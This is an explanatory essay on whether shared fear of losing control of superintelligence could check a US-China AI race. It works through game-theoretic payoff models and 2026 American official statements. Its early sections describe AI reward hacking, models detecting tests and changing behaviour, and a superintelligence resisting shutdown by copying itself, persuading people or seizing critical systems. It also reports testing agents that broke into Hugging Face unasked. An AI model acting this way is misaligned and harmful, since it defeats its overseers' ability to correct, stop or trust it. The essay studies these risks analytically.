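# Shared fear of uncontrollable AI as a check on a winner-take-all race between the United States and China

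## The argument that no country wins a race to uncontrollable AI

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and many American politicians and company heads describe the competition between them as a race. Some of them see the prize as superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. They expect whichever country builds it first to gain lasting dominance over the rest, which would make the race winner-take-all. Several researchers have answered that a country could build it first and still lose, because its own people might be unable to control it. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both accepted this, each would have reason to hold back as long as the other did, and the problem would become whether each could trust the other to do so.

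### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call superintelligence "only a theoretical possibility" for now. They think it could arrive soon after AI matches skilled people at most tasks, because AI systems would then speed up the work of building better ones. They see early signs of this speedup in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents already do.

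The word has also acquired a second, much wider meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The federal government now prefers "Super Intelligence" as the term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). An American official who has used the phrase since then may just mean an ordinary chatbot.

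Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Rendall and colleagues explain why it may be hard to give a machine the right goals. Developers train many systems by rewarding results that score well, and the score stands in for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward, and some have knowingly broken rules to do so. Training also shapes a system's behaviour without revealing the goals behind it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act quite differently once people put it to use. Leading models can now often detect when someone is testing them, and they sometimes adapt their behaviour, which makes such differences harder to find. To show that none of this requires malice, Rendall and colleagues borrow an image from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in which the person in charge of a hydroelectric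 project floods an anthill without having anything against ants.

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to believe that a superintelligence could simply be switched off. Almost any goal is harder to reach after a shutdown, so a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent one, whatever its goal. It might spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain leverage. These tactics would work as well against the engineers and soldiers of the country that built it as against anyone else's.

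"Loss of control" is the usual name for this outcome, but the phrase has no fixed meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a broader definition. It includes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could describe a fault that engineers repair within a week. In *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research compared existing definitions and found that some implicitly include failures of today's systems, while others implicitly exclude everything short of very advanced AI. Two officials who warn of "loss of control" can therefore be worried about quite different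 events.

The likelihood of the strict version is still disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or otherwise, by 2043. In experiments, AI systems have shown some of the behaviours needed to escape control, such as resisting shutdown and copying themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats these results as evidence about separate abilities, not as evidence that current systems could escape control altogether.

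### The case for racing, and Grace's reply

People who urge a race mostly argue from self-defence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lays out their reasoning before arguing against it. Nuclear weapons keep the peace between great powers because each can retaliate after an attack. A superintelligence might remove that ability, for instance by finding an enemy's missile submarines. A government that puts survival first could not tolerate a rival having one, so it had better build its own first. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the owners of superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission,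 which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as capable people can.

Trump still treats AI as a race that a country can win. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down.

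The case for racing holds only if superintelligence would bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match a gradual one, and would also defeat nuclear deterrence. Both assumptions are contested. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who expect spies to wipe out any lead. A country can also want generally better AI than its rival without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman judged in December 2024 that this milder aim was still dominant in American politics.

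The best-known reply accepts the assumptions but questions who would win. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who surveys AI scientists about the future of their field, made it in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), an essay for *TIME*. In a classic arms race, she wrote, both sides spend heavily and neither gains, yet whichever side stops will lose, and one side could at least in theory pull ahead and win. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", and in that case rushing can be the losing move even for a selfish player.

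Grace compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. One person reasons that a sprint might break the ice, but that he would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go at any moment. This belief that one's own side would race more safely is an easily recognised motive, and it is the hardest objection the argument faces. Grace listed several factors that affect whether haste loses, including how much safer a slower pace would be, how far one party's caution protects the others, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. She did not claim to have proved that haste always loses.

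In her later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she responds to the common objection that companies and countries are plainly racing. She argues that people can race even when the situation does not reward it. In her analogy, rival cities compete to be first to haul wooden horses through their own gates, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a neighbour's hurry is no evidence of what is inside.

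Katzke and Futerman used Grace's point to criticize the racers' own premises. Nuclear weapons are launched on human orders, whereas a superintelligence would act by itself, and much of its military value would come from that autonomy. Anyone who expects it to overpower the armed forces of a great power has to accept that it could also overpower those of the country that built it. They add that a sudden leap in ability, which the case for racing assumes, would leave engineers very little time to develop new methods of control, and that competition would divert money and staff from that work. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that the more decisive a weapon one believes superintelligence to be, the more harm one should expect if it escapes control.

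*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains it. Grace's phrase about AI as the winner therefore describes only part of the danger. A country would also lose the race if no one could control its power grid, finances and chain of command any longer.

### One change in the ranking

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, gives the disagreement a compact form. Suppose that each government either races or holds back. That makes four possible outcomes, which a government can rank from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The person who calls the race inescapable has the prisoner's dilemma in mind:

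| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side holds back** | 3 | 1 |
| **Own side races** | 4 | 2 |

In each column, racing scores higher than holding back (4 against 3 if the rival holds back, 2 against 1 if the rival races). Both governments follow the same reasoning, so both race and get their second-worst outcome, when joint restraint would have given each its second-best. Promises do not help, because each side gains by breaking them.

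The trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, looks almost the same:

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side holds back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Own side races** | 3 | 2 |

The only change is that the 3 and the 4 have swapped places, so joint restraint now ranks above racing alone. If a government expects its rival to hold back, it now does best by holding back too, but if it expects its rival to race, it still does best by racing. Two outcomes are therefore stable, both sides holding back and both racing, because neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Both governments prefer joint restraint, and only doubt about what the other will do could keep them from choosing it.

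Fear of losing control could produce this swap. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country's first choice is to race alone, because it then wins the prize uncontested. Racing alone falls to second, behind joint restraint, once leaders suspect that they might end up alone with a machine that does not obey them. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this ranking with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint and no more than 2 for any other outcome, though they say a mild preference would be enough. However, their ranking depends on three dangers combined: loss of control, a preventive war launched by the side that is falling behind, and the concentration of power in the few people who would command a superintelligence. An argument that relies on loss of control alone has to show that this fear is enough to put joint restraint first.

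The bottom row of the trust dilemma also holds only if the fear is not too strong, because racing against a racing rival makes sense only if one's own machine might stay under control. A leader who was certain that every superintelligence would escape would hold back whatever the rival did, and would need no assurances. The trust dilemma describes leaders between those extremes, and the boundaries depend on the values assigned to the danger and the prize.

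### What leaders would have to believe

For the swap to happen in both capitals at once, four things have to be true:

1. Leaders in Washington and in Beijing believe that people, their own engineers included, could lose control of a superintelligence.
2. They believe that the loss would strike the country that built it as well as its rival.
3. Each government knows that the other believes this.
4. The fear outweighs the prize of winning.

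All four concern what leaders think. Two governments could therefore hold back because of the argument even if superintelligence turned out to be easy to control, or race despite it even if control were impossible. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction. When they do, the first table still applies and the governments race.

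A leader may take the danger seriously but think it comes only from the other country's AI. An American leader who believes that Chinese engineers are careless and American ones are not has a reason to hurry, and a Chinese leader could reason the same way about Americans. Fear of uncontrollable AI can therefore check the race only if each leader believes that their own country could lose control of the AI it builds.

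The two tables show why each side needs to know how the other ranks the outcomes. Suppose that American leaders rank them as in the trust dilemma while Chinese leaders rank them as in the prisoner's dilemma. China races whatever the United States does, and the best American reply is to race too. Now suppose that both governments have the trust-dilemma ranking but each believes its rival has the other one. Each expects the other to race, so both do, just as they would if both had the prisoner's-dilemma ranking. Even correct guesses may not be enough. If Beijing knows that Washington fears uncontrollable AI but doubts that Washington knows Beijing fears it too, it has to consider that Washington might race out of suspicion. The full requirement is what theorists call common knowledge, in which both sides know something, know that the other knows it, and so on.

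Katzke and Futerman concede that a government may recognise uncontrollable AI as a threat to all humanity and still take the risk, because it thinks domination by its rival is more likely. We therefore couldn't predict what a head of state would do from a warning about AI, even a sincere one.

### Four questions for an official statement

Outsiders have to infer what leaders believe from speeches, laws, agreements and spending decisions, where the phrase "loss of control" has several meanings. It can mean misuse, as when a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, or an accident in which a system fails and people recover it. It can also mean loss of political control, where a government's hold on information or society weakens, or a small group uses AI to seize the state. Only a fourth meaning, an AI system that defeats its makers, fits the argument that no country wins the race. The other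 three can justify tighter security or stricter censorship, and a government can pursue either without slowing its AI development.

To make this argument, a speaker must also count whoever builds the uncontrollable AI among its victims. Warning about the other country's reckless AI doesn't meet this test, and neither does mentioning "risks" without saying who would suffer them.

The weight of a statement also depends on the speaker's authority. A president or a Party general secretary can commit a state, a minister can do so within limits, and a scientist who advises them can only persuade. Even a text that a leader signs may reflect the drafter's concerns more than the leader's.

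Finally, did the speaker's government follow up with a costly signal? This is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said, such as giving up a capability it wanted or letting foreigners inspect its computing centres. Words without such an act come close to cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice, though a government that breaks a public pledge does lose some credibility. Katzke and Futerman class such a pledge as a "relatively weak" commitment.

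A warning can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on AI loss of control, one speaker describes a technology that could undermine human agency "regardless of which nation develops it". This is close to the right kind of loss, and the country that builds the technology is clearly among the victims. But the speaker works through a think tank and doesn't commit any government to anything. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" has ample authority, but it expresses the belief that the argument would have to overturn.

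## How fear of losing control changes the payoffs of racing

Ranking the outcomes shows that fear of losing control can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but not how much fear this takes. Since 2013, researchers have built models that assign numbers to the outcomes, and the most detailed of these can be used to calculate roughly where the change happens. Nobody has measured these numbers in real governments, but the models can still show which beliefs have to be strong, and on which side, before a selfish state would hold back.

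### Where fear enters the early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number representing their enmity.

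If two teams race at full enmity, skill varies over the same range as safety, and nobody knows who is ahead, the formulas put the risk of disaster at 50 per cent. Halving the enmity removes the risk. At full enmity, letting both teams see each other's skill raises the risk to 67 per cent, because a team with a narrow lead then knows that it must skimp on safety to stay ahead. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and economic work on the race, including *Racing to Ruin* (2026), still cites it.

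At full enmity, a team values a rival's success at 0, the same as a disaster. No team in this model can consider a disaster worse than defeat, so the model cannot represent a leader who fears uncontrollable AI more than the rival.

Katzke and Futerman, who argue that the race is a trust dilemma, give an example in which a government fears losing control of a superintelligence but builds it anyway. American leaders are about to develop a superintelligence and see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. They care above all about survival and consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so they take the smaller risk and build.

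They would change their minds and hold back if they either put China's chance of building below 10 per cent or thought loss of control at least two and a quarter times as bad as Chinese dominance. The second threshold assumes that Chinese engineers had the same 10 per cent chance of losing control. In the example, they don't trust China or fear AI enough to meet either condition.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) have in mind and revise its payoffs in three steps. The table gives one country's payoff in each situation, and only the order of the numbers matters.

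| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

After the first revision, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Counting the dangers lowers the payoff of a joint race, but racing alone still has a higher payoff than joint restraint. The incentive to race alone disappears only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning would bring dominance. Most of their reasons are unrelated to control: a rival might be only slightly behind, steal the leading system or sabotage it. They do add that very rapid progress would make it more likely that nobody controlled the result, in which case no country would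 dominate. Their last row therefore depends on much more than fear of uncontrollable AI.

The paper could have given the fear of losing control a larger role. A country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, yet the first revision of the payoffs leaves that country's payoff at 4. A footnote mentions that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but the paper doesn't pursue the point.

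All these models assume that racing makes a disaster more likely, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why it would. Much safety research tests AI systems for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. The results are of little use to developers who can't stop after a bad result without falling too far behind. Racing also leaves less time for research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them.

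Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that will race whatever happens. They think no real rival is that committed, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

### Comparing the danger with the gain from being first

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two identical countries. It covers artificial general intelligence, not superintelligence. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to safety. One country is certain to finish first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries'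 payoffs fall by c.

If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That improvement is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also lowers the country's payoff by c. If the improvement is worth more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable and the game is a trust dilemma.

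Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that accelerating alone brings an advantage worth 2. A country gets 6 from joint restraint whether c is 1 or 3. If c is 1, it gets 7 from accelerating alone, so it accelerates. If c is 3, it gets only 5 from accelerating alone, so it holds back as long as its rival does.

The other stable outcome, in which both countries accelerate, remains however large c is. If its rival accelerates, a country in this example gets 6 − c by accelerating too and 4 − c by holding back, so accelerating is better by 2 whatever the value of c. Both countries incur c as soon as either accelerates, so a country can't avoid it by holding back alone.

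*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this logic further. In its model, the catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and the size of the disaster has no effect on the race. The two models differ on whether a country that holds back makes a disaster less likely. If its restraint changes nothing, even extreme fear gives it no reason to stop. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint lowers the risk only if the rival also holds back.

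The term c also covers much more than loss of control. It includes terrorists using AI to make weapons and instability between great powers that leads to war. Two governments could therefore find that the comparison favors cooperation even if neither worried much about losing control of AI.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, in which the countries earn something from ordinary progress until artificial general intelligence arrives. If the baseline pace earns more in the meantime, restraint can last even when c is too small to support it in a single decision. But commercial pressure could just as easily favour acceleration. Suppose each country fixes its pace at the start and the technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. If acceleration earns more per round, their condition for restraint requires c to exceed the first-mover gain by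 nine times that extra amount. A fear strong enough to support restraint in a single decision might therefore be too weak to support it over many rounds.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), gives the danger a similar role. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each do best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, including misuse and misaligned AI.

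*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) keeps the prisoner's dilemma by assuming instead that governments value being ahead of their rival more than safety, because defeat looks immediate and misalignment looks like a problem for later. A country that pauses to improve safety becomes less secure if its opponent continues, so both cut safety work to the minimum. Leaders who thought the danger from misalignment was close would not share these priorities.

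### A price on losing control

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a government fears uncontrolled superintelligence more than it values winning the race, a moratorium on developing superintelligence can be in its own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on that development until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Another, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not wholly independent.

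Their model has two countries, a leader and a follower, and each either races or pauses. Five quantities determine the payoffs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far the leader is ahead | 0 if the countries are equal |
| W | Winner's advantage: how much the loser of a safe race misses | 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything) |
| C | Cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1 | Can exceed 1 |
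| σ | Technological uncertainty | Above 0 |
| s | Safety level: the chance that the winner keeps control | 1 for a pause, 0.85 for racing |

Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of researchers. Typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5 per cent, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes about as bad. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31 per cent. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent as a judgement between these estimates, and they acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain.

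A country's expected payoff, writing r for its rival's safety level, is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The first part of the formula applies if the country wins. It either keeps control, with probability s, and receives 1, or loses control and suffers a loss of C. The second part applies if the rival wins. If the rival keeps control, the country receives whatever the winner's advantage leaves it. If the rival loses control, the country again suffers a loss of C. The formula thus includes the belief on which the argument depends, that an escaped superintelligence does the same damage to its builder as to everyone else.

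If both countries race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap and a larger σ makes the gap matter less. A country that races while its rival pauses adds 0.15 to its side of the gap, the same amount as the safety it gives up. If σ is 0.1 and the countries are otherwise equal, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two countries always builds it. σ actually measures luck, because a lead or a sprint has less effect on who wins when σ is larger.

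Each country has two thresholds for C, which makes four in all. Above its cooperation threshold, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral threshold, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. The thresholds are then:

- cooperation threshold: C = [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1
- unilateral threshold: C = [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

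The same formulas apply to the leader and the follower, but with different values of q. The follower's q is larger because its rival is more likely to win, so the follower must be more afraid of losing control before it will pause.

Together the thresholds produce four situations, or "worlds". In Preemption, C is so low that both countries race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma and some less symmetrical cases. In Trust, the countries face the trust dilemma, and the outcome depends on each side's confidence in the other. In Safe Harmony, C is high enough that both pause. Subversion occurs only when the countries are unequal, and in it the leader pauses while the follower uses the chance to catch up.

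### How much fear is enough

The figures from here to the end of the next part are calculated from these formulas and do not appear in the paper. They are for two equally capable countries in a winner-take-all race, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and s = 0.85.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race against a pauser | Both race | Pause against a racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
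| C = 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

A country that races against a pauser wins with probability 0.82. When C is 3, a win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.40. If the country loses, its cautious rival builds a safe superintelligence and the country gets nothing. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.82 × 0.40, or about 0.33.

Each of the three rows describes a different game. At C = 1 the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and at C = 3 a trust dilemma. At C = 10 pausing is best whatever the rival does, though only by a small margin if the rival races. The game changes at about C = 1.6, where pausing together becomes stable, and again at about C = 8.9, where pausing becomes the best reply even to a rival that races.

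When W is 1, defeat is worth 0, victory 1 and loss of control −C. If leaders facing certain defeat could gamble on victory at some risk of losing control, those with a C of 1.6 would accept a risk of up to about 39 per cent, while those with a C of 8.9 would refuse anything above about 10 per cent. Joint restraint between equals can therefore be stable even if both governments are quite willing to gamble to avoid defeat. Restraint without a partner requires a far more cautious government.

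Neither threshold is a constant of nature. Changing one setting at a time gives the following values for equal countries.

| Setting | Joint restraint is stable above | Pausing is best even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Smaller prize for winning (W = 0.7) | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| More luck in the race (σ = 0.2) | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5 per cent risk (s = 0.95) | C = 2.9 | C = 5.2 |
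| Racing carries a 30 per cent risk (s = 0.70) | C = 0.6 | C = 21.3 |

A smaller prize or a more random contest makes restraint easier, as Roussel and colleagues also report. Raising the risk from 15 to 30 per cent lowers the threshold for joint restraint but more than doubles the threshold for pausing while the other country races. In the model, the country that takes more risk also moves faster, so a reckless rival becomes both more dangerous and more likely to win. Evidence that racing is dangerous could therefore help two governments if they trust each other, but do little otherwise. Evidence of a danger that brought no extra speed would favour restraint more strongly.

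### Fear on one side and unequal countries

Suppose one government rates the harm from losing control at 6 and the other rates it at 1, and all else is equal. The less worried government is below both of its thresholds, so it races. The more worried one then gets −0.48 by racing and −0.55 by pausing, so racing is still its better option, although its fear makes both look terrible.

If the worried government's C were 10 instead, it would pause, but its rival would keep racing. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the rival would probably win.

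Governments that fear uncontrollable AI equally can also fail to stop racing. Suppose both put C at 2, which is above the threshold of 1.6 for evenly matched countries, but one leads by 0.3, twice the boost that a country gets from racing. The follower then races while the leader pauses. If both paused, the follower would have only a 5 per cent chance of winning. Racing raises that to 18 per cent and doubles its payoff from 0.05 to 0.10, despite the danger.

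In this case, the leader's restraint has little to do with fear. Both of its thresholds are below zero, so it would pause even if it thought losing control no worse than defeat. If it pauses while the follower races, it still has an 82 per cent chance of winning, and it would keep control of what it built. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 95 per cent but add a 15 per cent risk of losing control after a win. An observer who saw a confident leader slow down therefore could not conclude that it feared its own AI.

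A smaller gap can be worse. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and both governments still have a C of 2, the follower races, and the leader has to race too, even though it would have preferred a joint pause. If the countries were equal, the same level of fear would have made joint restraint possible. The gap must exceed about 0.13 for there to be any level of C at which the leader pauses while the follower races.

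More fear can close the gap in incentives. When the leader is 0.3 ahead, the follower prefers to pause alongside it once C passes 3.9. The leader pauses in any case, so both then stop without needing much trust. But the country that is behind has to be the more frightened one, and a government that is losing a race has an obvious reason to play down its dangers.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result, summarised in its title. In every round of its game, a player earns more by developing unsafely, whatever the other player does. Two players who always act safely earn a total of 59. Two who never do would earn 68 before accounting for a risk that accumulates during the race, so they do worse than the safe pair once that risk exceeds about 13 per cent. In the game, each player's risk affects only that player, whereas an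 uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both countries.

### What the models leave out

The word "pause" is misleading in the model by Roussel and colleagues, because two countries that pause still develop superintelligence, with perfect safety, and one of them wins. When W is 1, each government that pauses therefore accepts a 50 per cent chance that the other will dominate it. Real leaders who feared domination might find that hard to agree to.

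The payoffs are different under a true halt, in which countries agree to build nothing. Suppose a country that breaks the agreement is certain to finish first but still has a 15 per cent risk of losing control. A government that values the halt at 0.50 prefers to keep the agreement once C passes about 2.3. That threshold falls to about 0.7 for a government that is fairly content with the present and values the halt at 0.75, and rises to 4 for one that values it at only 0.25. The fear needed for a moratorium therefore depends partly on how satisfied each country is with the existing balance of power.

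The model also ends when one country builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own and lose control of it. The winner's caution would then protect nobody for long unless the winner could stop the loser. The model also leaves out countries other than the two main rivals, options that fall between racing and a full pause, and domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues illustrate the last of these with an American governing party whose short election cycle encourages decisions that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

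The treatment of beliefs is a more serious gap for an argument about shared fear. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the benefits and risks in the same way. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective quantity and leave different beliefs about it to future work. The example with costs of 6 and 1 departs from their set-up by giving each side its own C, but still assumes that each government knows the other's. Neither group explains how a government would learn the other's C.

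Roussel and colleagues offer evidence that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement two months later that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. The paper also lists President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that November, and the founding of safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Roussel and colleagues infer that a moratorium may be closer to serving states' interests than people commonly assume, though they concede that competition still dominates.

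None of these items measures C. A person can sign a letter or set up an institute while thinking that losing to a rival would be worse than a small risk of catastrophe. Most of the evidence also comes from Western countries. The list includes no Chinese officials and no polls of Chinese citizens, so it cannot show that concern has risen on both sides. In these models, if concern rises on only one side, the other keeps racing.

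## What American officials and AI leaders say about losing control

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had asked them to attack it. Heads of the biggest AI companies took the incident as a sign that they could lose control of their own products, and in September several backed slowing AI development. President Trump talked about possible controls in July, but by September he was blaming such warnings on "negative forces".

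### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

The U.S. government had considered the danger before. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. It listed evading human control through deception among the abilities that would make a model a threat to national security, alongside helping amateurs build weapons and carrying out cyberattacks. This is the kind of loss of control the argument depends on, and most of the developers who had to report were American. But the order only required them to report and set no limit on what they could build.

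Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. The White House was still calling Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" in June 2026, in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

In 2024, by contrast, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which has only an advisory role, proposed pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) through "a Manhattan Project-like program", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The proposal assumes that control will not be a problem. But the original Manhattan Project built a bomb, which could not act on its own as an AGI might.

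Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, it presents victory as an economic and national security imperative. The plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does, and it recommends a research programme on understanding and controlling AI, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The stated concern is that the armed forces cannot rely on a system they cannot predict, which someone could accept without believing that AI might overpower the country that built it.

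### The White House in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Trump said his administration was weighing controls on AI but warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*, 2026). He sounded less open to controls in September. On the 13th, a day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, Trump told reporters in Ireland that critics he did not name were "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but gave no details (Superville and Tang).

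On the flight home, Trump said that he would not downplay concerns about AI and that the technology would bring "more good than bad", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). On 14 September he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Such a president might well restrain a reckless company or deter a foreign rival, but would be little help against an AI that no one could control. Trump gave no sign of having that danger in mind, and the loss he described was to China.

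Vice President JD Vance was more cautious. He told reporters the same day that the administration was "concerned" about AI and wanted to regulate it "smartly". But he found it odd that so many leading AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He suspected that the companies' request hid some other purpose, whereas in Katja Grace's analogy the horse is AI itself.

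An earlier remark by Vance comes closer to the trust dilemma. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he did not know whether the United States could pause AI if it proved dangerous. He said China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI. His objection concerned China's likely behaviour, so a credible Chinese pause might answer it. But he did not say he would prefer a joint pause to an American victory, and a leader would hesitate in the same way under the first table in this account as under the second.

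The strongest official text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" here has the administration's wide sense of AI of every kind. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they accepted:

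1. Controls inside the company to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, both during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all the others.

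The first layer also covers help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and the companies are to make sure their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". An American president has therefore signed a text that treats misalignment in American AI as something to watch for. But the failures it describes are ones a company could notice and fix, and it does not mention an AI system that nobody could stop.

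The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text does not rule out later laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

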